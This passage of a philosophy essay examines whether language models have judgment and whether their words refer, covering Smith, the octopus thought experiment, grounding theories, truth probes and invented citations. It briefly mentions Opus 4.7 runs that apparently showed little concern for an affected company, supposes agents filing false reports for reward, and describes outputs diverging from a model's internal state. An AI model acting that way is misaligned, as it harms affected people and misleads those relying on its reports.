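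On the more useful reading, the four Opus 4.7 runs did not all fail in the same way. In two of them, the model explained the company away as part of the exercise, like a chess player deciding that bishops sometimes change colour. In the other two, it may have taken the company to be real, just as a burglar knows that the house is real. Those two runs may show a lack of concern for the company, which would be a failure of judgment in Smith's ethical sense, but they don't show a failure to take something as an object.

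### Smith's verdict on deep learning

In 2019, Smith wrote that neither deep learning nor any other approach then available would lead to genuine intelligence. He thought none had begun to address what building judgment would involve. Mitchell now credits reckoning with achievements that include gold medals in mathematics competitions, complex code and fluent conversation. Developers have also let language models run programs and searches, so the models can check some of their own claims.

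Mitchell thinks that Smith's verdict still holds. In her view, language models receive the world "on a silver platter", already divided into things by the people who wrote their training text. A defender of the verdict could say that the calendar agent relies on a vast record of how programmers test their work, and that its corrections are excellent reckoning. On this view, the real test is how a system copes where nobody has written down the standards. Mitchell compares such situations to a door in a children's book about a museum that claims to contain everything. The door is labelled "Everything Else" and leads outside.

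A critic could reply that an agent holds a representation to account when it withdraws a claim because of a test, which is something reckoning systems can't do by Smith's definition. People also inherit most of their standards from others, so inheriting them can't disqualify a machine. And since Smith described judgment as something to which human thinking "should aspire", people must often fall short of it, so lapses like those of Opus 4.7 can't show by themselves that a system has no judgment.

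The critic seems right about deference in narrow domains, but the defender is right that success there is little evidence about "everything else". A better test would give an agent unfamiliar material for which its learned standards are wrong, as the girl's were about caterpillars. The agent would have to suspect the evidence, check it, and only then give up the standard. Suppose an agent did this repeatedly, even when a false report would have brought it more reward. To deny that it cares, Smith's defenders would have to explain what caring is and how they know the agent lacks it. Smith expected that people would soon have to live with "synthetic intelligent creatures" of their own design, so he doesn't seem to have ruled out a machine passing.

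## Whether a language model's words refer to things in the world

When an agent withdraws a claim about leap years after a failed test, it seems to treat the calendar as the standard for whether the claim is correct. A sceptic can describe the same episode without mentioning the calendar, by saying that the agent received a string of characters from the test and replaced its earlier string with one that fits the test's output better. Answering the sceptic requires explaining how a word produced by a network trained on text can be about anything.

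In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published a thought experiment that supports the sceptic. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at statistics, and it gradually learns which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering as one of the islanders.

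At first the other islander notices nothing. When she describes a coconut catapult she has built, the octopus calls it a great idea because similar messages used to get similar replies. But when a bear attacks her and she writes that she has some sticks and asks how to defend herself, the octopus can't give a useful answer. Bender and Koller conclude that it never learned what the messages meant.

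The bear is the weaker part of the story, because language models' training text contains a great deal about bears, and a current chatbot would have sensible advice about the sticks. But an octopus that had overheard a million conversations about bears would also answer well without ever having met one. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) point out in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that Bender and Koller mainly argue that a system can't *learn* how words relate to things from the form of messages alone. That is a separate question from whether the system's words do refer to things.

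Stevan Harnad raised a similar worry in 1990 about the symbols in early AI programs. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his example of someone who tries to learn Chinese, as a first language, from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads her only to more Chinese words, so she never learns what any of them refer to.

Mitchell applies a different point of Smith's to language models, which is that they start with a world that people have already divided into things. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, she recalls a lecture in which Herbert Simon, a pioneer of symbolic AI, said that everything of interest in cognition takes longer than 100 milliseconds, the time one needs to recognise one's mother. Douglas Hofstadter thought that everything of interest happens within those 100 milliseconds. When a model reads "my mother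 came in", somebody else has already recognised the mother and taken her to be one person. The model's word "mother" may still refer, because people also take over many distinctions from others, such as the one between elms and beeches, and their words still refer.

### Luke and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen use an example to argue that a language model's words can refer to things in the world. Luke, who has just started a logic class, has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which claims that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts this claim to a friend. What he says is false, because Kurt Gödel proved the result. The friend also sees that some ants have happened to form the same sentence in the sand. The ants haven't said anything, true or false.

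Luke's text can make a false claim about Peano only if his word "Peano" refers to Peano. Yet his one substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel, and he couldn't tell the two men apart. Mandelkern and Linzen follow the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who held that reference depends largely on facts outside the speaker's head. Luke's word refers to Peano because he got it from people who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano. Putnam added that speakers often defer to experts, so someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still says something false if she points at an elm and calls it a beech.

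A model trained on the sentence that Luke read gets the name from the same people he did. If it then produces the sentence, its lack of experience of Peano is no reason to class it with the ants, since Luke has no experience of him either. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that whether the model's word refers depends on whether the model belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" leads back to Peano. They argue that the model looks more like Luke than like the ants because it talks with people in ordinary ways, but they don't claim to have proved that its word refers. By the same reasoning, the octopus's word "bear" might refer to bears, even if its advice is useless.

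A history of use is not enough for a word to refer, though. Suppose a program picks words at random from a list compiled from mathematics books, and one day prints Luke's sentence. Its "Peano" has as good a history as his. Coelho Mollo and Millière class the output of random sentence generators with the ants' trail, which seems right, because the way people use "Peano" doesn't affect where the program puts it. A language model is different in this respect, because it would use the name differently if its training text had.

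### Does the model have to intend anything?

Kripke himself thought that a person who picks up a name through a chain of speakers must also intend to use it for the same thing as those she heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to her pet aardvark got the name from people who were talking about the emperor, but she isn't talking about him. If language models have no intentions, this requirement would exclude them.

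Mandelkern and Linzen reject a strong version of this requirement, on which a speaker refers to whatever fits her substantial beliefs. On that version, Luke would be referring to Gödel, because he intends to talk about the man who proved incompleteness. But Luke also intends to use the name as others do, which is the modest intention Kripke described. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that one can intend to refer to something while knowing nothing about its nature, so Luke's ability to refer despite his ignorance doesn't show that a model could refer without intentions.

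This is a good reply, since Luke and the model differ in exactly the respect that the objection is about. In Kripke's example, though, the intention is needed to settle whether a use of "Napoleon" continues the chain from the emperor or starts a new one from the aardvark. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she has named her aardvark Napoleon, then asks what Napoleon should eat and, later, who commanded the French at Austerlitz. A competent chatbot will mention termites in the first answer and the emperor in the second. Something in the network must keep the two uses of the name apart, and researchers could look for it and try to switch it, as they did with the representations of discs in Othello-GPT.

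Such a state would do what Kripke needed an intention to do. A critic may still deny that the state is an intention, because intending to refer also involves wanting to tell somebody something. That would be a reason to deny that the *model* refers to Napoleon, but Mandelkern and Linzen leave that question open and ask only whether its words refer. Words can refer even when nobody intended the sentence they appear in. For example, a railway station announcement assembled from recorded words can refer to the 10.15 to Leeds.

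The station's announcement has derived intentionality, because what it refers to depends on the people who set up the system. The sceptic could therefore accept that a model's words refer, but say that they do so only in this derived way. A reply to her would have to show that something inside the model is about trains or emperors without anyone having to interpret it that way.

### Five kinds of grounding

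Coelho Mollo and Millière take up this task. Language models compute with *vectors*, which are long lists of numbers, and the *vector grounding problem* is how those vectors could have meaning that doesn't depend on an interpreter. People use the word "grounding" for several relations, so Coelho Mollo and Millière begin by separating them:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word "dog" to |
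|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | The system's own sights, sounds and movements to do with dogs |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation means by "dog" |
| Epistemic | Stored information about dogs, for example in a database |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. Each of the other kinds connects one representation to another, without explaining how the second comes to be about dogs. Harnad's own solution, for example, was to connect symbols to sensory representations. But if a mental image of a dog is about dogs, that must be because of some relation between the image and dogs, such as resemblance, and the grounding would come from that relation. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow one partial exception. The meaning of "and" may consist entirely in the inferences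 people draw with it, but "and" doesn't stand for a thing in the world.

The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) uses two conditions from teleosemantics for referential grounding. A state must have the right causal and informational relations to a thing, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying information about that thing.

Models meet the causal condition indirectly. What people write about dogs depends partly on what dogs do. Even the order of words often matches the order of events, as in Caesar's "veni, vidi, vici". This connection depends on people's reports, but so do many of our own connections to things. Hardly anyone has been near enriched uranium, yet people can still think about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a model as one more link in the chain of testimony.

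### How training could supply a function

The selection condition is harder to meet, because developers first train a model only to predict the next word. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument therefore concerns *preference tuning*, a later stage in which people compare pairs of answers and training makes the model more likely to give the one they prefer. In the simplest case, people prefer the more truthful answer. Training then keeps internal states that carry information about the world because they help to produce such answers. If the states arose this way, they have a function that they can fail to perform.

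One common method, direct preference optimisation, reduces this quantity for each pair of answers:

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(P(better) / P₀(better)) − ln(P(worse) / P₀(worse))])

P is the probability that the model now gives to an answer, P₀ is the probability it gave before tuning, β controls how far tuning may change the model, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose β is 1 and a judge prefers the answer "Canberra" to "Sydney" as the capital of Australia. Before tuning, the bracket is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. If tuning doubles the probability of "Canberra" and halves that of "Sydney", the bracket becomes ln 4 and the loss falls to about 0.22. No term in the formula stands for the city itself, which affects the training only through the judge's choice.

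That allows a version of the disjunction problem. Suppose judges compare 10,000 pairs of answers and choose the true answer in 9,700 but a popular falsehood in the other 300. A state that tracks what the judges will accept would earn the reward every time, while one that tracks the truth would earn it only 9,700 times, so training slightly favours the first. The image classifier whose annotators mislabelled a hoverfly raised the same difficulty. Coelho Mollo and Millière think worries about determinate content are misguided if theories of content are treated as scientific explanations. But a scientist would predict different answers to the 300 questions depending on which content the state has, so the difference matters to scientific explanation too.

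A defender can say that truth explains most of the successes, since the judges usually chose an answer because they knew it was true. Millikan would defend a detector that often gives false alarms in the same way. Even if the state tracks only what judges accept, it is still about something outside language, which is people's opinions. That would refute a sceptic who says that models represent only patterns of words, but people's opinions would be an odd source for the meaning of the word "Canberra".

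Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest, more tentatively, that predicting text can supply such functions by itself. Each fact can be described in many ways. If a text places each of 1,000 cities in its country in 50 different phrasings, a network could memorise 50,000 sentences, or it could learn 1,000 facts and 50 phrasings. The second method takes far less storage, so training should favour it. They cite Othello-GPT as an example, but it is unclear whether that network represents a board or only a list of moves. Similarly, a network that learned the cities by the second method might store that Lyon is in France, or only that the word "Lyon" goes with the word "France".

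The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects to the argument from tuning because he finds it odd that a "relatively marginal procedure" should make the difference between having intentionality and lacking it, when earlier training accounts for nearly everything impressive about a model. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that impressive performance and meaning are separate matters, since even a simple animal can have meaningful states, which a complex machine may lack entirely. The answer is fair, but their theory has a strange consequence, which they accept. Suppose two models have identical weights, one because of preference tuning and the other because of a freak accident during training on text prediction. States that get their content from tuning would have that content only in the first model, although both models would answer every question alike. No experiment on the networks could tell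 them apart, so probes and edits alone cannot settle whether a model meets the theory's conditions.

### Whose success was it?

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that teleosemantics became credible through cases like the frog's, in which an animal goes hungry when its detector misfires. When a language model produces a falsehood, it instead gets a lower score from someone who already knows the truth. He therefore concludes that the model's selection history is connected to the world only through human raters.

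Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that this concerns how the model's states come to be about the world and doesn't settle whether they are. A child who learns about uranium also depends on other people's contact with it. But Cojocariu also argues that animals and children connect with things through repeated encounters that matter to them, before they have any words. A child already has a stable pattern of experience with cats when she hears "cat", and reference arises when she coordinates that pattern with the community's use of the word. Language models learn the public use of the word but have no experience to coordinate it with.

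If people had to encounter a thing to refer to it, most couldn't refer to uranium. Cojocariu could say instead that a person's experience as a whole anchors her language, so that "uranium" is connected to the world through words like "metal", "heavy" and "dig". This is more plausible, and it identifies a real difference between people and models trained only on text. But he also denies that a cat's connection with a mouse has any content. That makes it hard to say what the cat gets wrong when it pounces on a toy, and it means he needs some other explanation of why experience, and not just causal contact, makes words refer.

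Another reply, from Wojciech Kryszak in a comment on a blog post about the published paper, compares models with much simpler machines. He observes that engineers also tune the controller of an industrial process until its internal states guide it to success, and that a human judges the success there too. By the two conditions, a number inside an oven's controller might be about the oven's temperature. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, since they claim only that a model's states have content, not that the model understands anything. Burge would call the controller's content trivial, as he does a thermostat's. If he is right, a model's states must meet those conditions and also help explain what the model does, as the taxi network's errors about position explained some of its illegal turns. Landau and Keren similarly demand that researchers find out which later parts of a model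 use a state and what they use it for.

### Pictures and bodies

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model's words can refer to things in the world without a camera or a robot's body, because tuning on text can supply the necessary function. They also argue that adding a camera or a body is not enough. They doubt that CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions, represents anything beyond what the matching requires. In SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps and a robot carries them out, but the robot's body adds nothing to what the model's words are about because the robot's success or failure never changes the model.

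The argument about SayCan is convincing, but the argument about CLIP seems hard to reconcile with the claims about text. If training on word prediction can favour internal states that track cities because tracking them is the efficient way to predict, then training on matching photographs with captions should favour states that track dogs for the same reason. The photographs also come from cameras pointed at real dogs, whereas a dog described in text may be invented.

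Newer robot models are a better case and much closer to the frog. In the blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, which learn from images, language and records of movement together. Training keeps some of their internal states because these help the robot choose actions that work. If the model misjudges where a cup is and the gripper closes on empty air, the attempt fails because of the cup's actual position, even if an engineer records the failure.

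### Probes for truth

Whatever gives a model's words their meaning, a system that uses words about the world should distinguish how things are from what a text says about them. Researchers have looked for this distinction by training truth probes to tell a model's activity on true statements from its activity on false ones. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that a probe trained on one subject, such as which country a city is in, often worked on others. When they added the probe's direction to the model's activity, the model treated false statements as true.

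Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that probes that had worked on plain statements could fail on the same statements with "not" added. Lennart Bürger and colleagues later partly explained this. They found one direction in the model's activity that separates true from false statements in general, and another whose relation to truth reverses when a statement is negated. A probe trained only on plain statements mixes the two directions, so it can fail on negated ones.

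A probe for truth may also have found something that merely accompanies truth. True statements about cities are more common in print than false ones. Statements that pull truth and popularity apart are therefore essential:

| Statement | True? | Commonly stated? |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | Yes | Yes |
| The red of a matador's cape is not what angers the bull | Yes | Less often |
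| The red of a matador's cape is what angers the bull | No | Often |
| Canberra is the capital of Austria | No | No |

A probe that has seen only statements like those in the top and bottom rows could be detecting either property.

Collin Burns and colleagues tried in 2022 to find truth without using any labels. They took a question, attached "yes" to one copy and "no" to another, and trained a probe to give the copies probabilities p and q that minimise

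(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)².

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero if either probability is 0. Truth satisfies both conditions because exactly one of the two answers is right, but so does any other property that exactly one of the copies has. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed this by proof and experiment in 2023. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice to each text, the probe's output could match Alice's opinion instead of the truth.

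Williams and colleagues distinguish the *vehicle* of a representation, the internal activity that carries it, from its content. A truth probe may find a vehicle that affects the model's output, but the vehicle's content could still be "true", "widely believed" or "what Alice would say". A better experiment would give the model a text that places Canberra in Austria, then ask both where the text places Canberra and where Canberra actually is. If the model has a separate state for each, changing the state that represents the text's claim should alter only the model's report of the text.

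A model's output can also diverge from its internal state. A model writing lines for a character who believes that the earth is flat will produce false statements without necessarily making a mistake. In 2024, Hadas Orgad and colleagues found cases in which a model repeatedly gave a wrong answer although a probe could identify the right one from the model's internal activity. Their probes for errors also transferred poorly between different kinds of task, which suggests that there may be no single internal mark of truth. All of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so they are better evidence about the method than about current systems.

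### A citation to a paper that doesn't exist

Suppose a student asks a model without internet access for a source on how frogs judge size, and it cites "Harlow (1987), 'Size and distance in the feeding of frogs'", a paper that does not exist. The model has plainly told the student something false, given what the words mean in English, but it is less clear whether anything in the model misrepresented the world.

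In training, a prediction is correct if it matches the next word of an existing document. The model's answer can't be defended as correct in that sense, because no document exists for it to match. The model's probabilities can still be accurate. If it gives "Harlow" and 99 other surnames a probability of 1% each, that may be a very good estimate of how often each surname would appear in such a place. But the system has to pick one surname to produce an answer, and the student reads "Harlow" as a definite claim, even though nothing in the model singled out Harlow as the author.

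In that case the internal state doesn't misrepresent who wrote the paper, even though the sentence is false. The name "Harlow" doesn't refer to anyone, because no chain of use leads from it to an author. On a causal theory it resembles "Vulcan", the name astronomers gave to a planet that turned out not to exist, although the astronomers were trying to explain something they had observed.

Other internal states could lie behind the same sentence:

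| What the model's activity indicates | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Harlow wrote such a paper | The model misrepresents the literature |
| No such paper is known | The output contradicts the internal state |
| Only what a citation looks like | The sentence is false, but no internal state misrepresents a paper |

Asking again in fresh conversations would help to tell these apart. If the model names Harlow in 19 out of 20 conversations, it probably has a stable state that links Harlow to the topic. If it gives 20 different surnames, the last row is more likely. Researchers could then look for the state. If they find one that indicates a paper by Harlow, removing it should stop the model from naming Harlow and from answering follow-up questions as if the paper existed.

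Coelho Mollo and Millière note that a model can be prone to inventing things and still have states about the world, as long as tuning selected those states for accuracy. If tuning rewarded correct citations, a model that invents a citation fails to meet that standard. But a system can fail at a task without misrepresenting anything, as a frog does when it looks the wrong way and catches no fly. The invented citation is a misrepresentation only if a particular state of the model was applied to the literature and represented it incorrectly.

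### Looking it up

Suppose the model can search a library catalogue. It looks for a paper by Harlow that it has cited, finds nothing and withdraws the citation. It has then corrected itself against something other than its own output. A sceptic can object that the catalogue only sent it more text. This is true, but that text depends on what is in the catalogue today, whereas the model's training text stopped at some date. Other tools give the model more direct contact with the world. If it reads a thermometer in a cold store, someone who leaves the door open changes the reading within minutes, without writing anything.

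Like the robot that finds an empty slot, the model needs something like Evans's simple theory to interpret an empty result. Otherwise it might withdraw every citation whenever the network is down.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also ask whether the content in such a system belongs to the language model, to the model and its tools together, or to a loop of actions over time. The answer is unclear, but their point about SayCan suggests that if developers add a thermometer to a finished model, the model's own states gain no new function, though the larger system may gain one. If they train the model further and reward it for keeping the cold store at the right temperature, its states can acquire functions that depend on the cold store itself.

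A word can also refer to one thing while the internal state that produces it represents something else. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's internal contents may be partly alien, dividing the world in ways that suit prediction and reward but match no human concept. A model's word "elm" could then refer to elms, because generations of English speakers have used it that way, while the state that produces it tracks some mixture of tree, street name and disease.

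For the same reason, referring to a thing requires much less than taking it as an object. Luke can refer to Peano without knowing how to find out that he is wrong about him. In the laboratory with the two vials, a model could write "Ana's vial is in slot 4" and refer to the right vial, because the technician uses the name that way, but still send the robot to Ben's. Conversely, an infant who watches a toy duck go behind a screen has no word for it, but she may keep track of it as one thing and look for it where it went.
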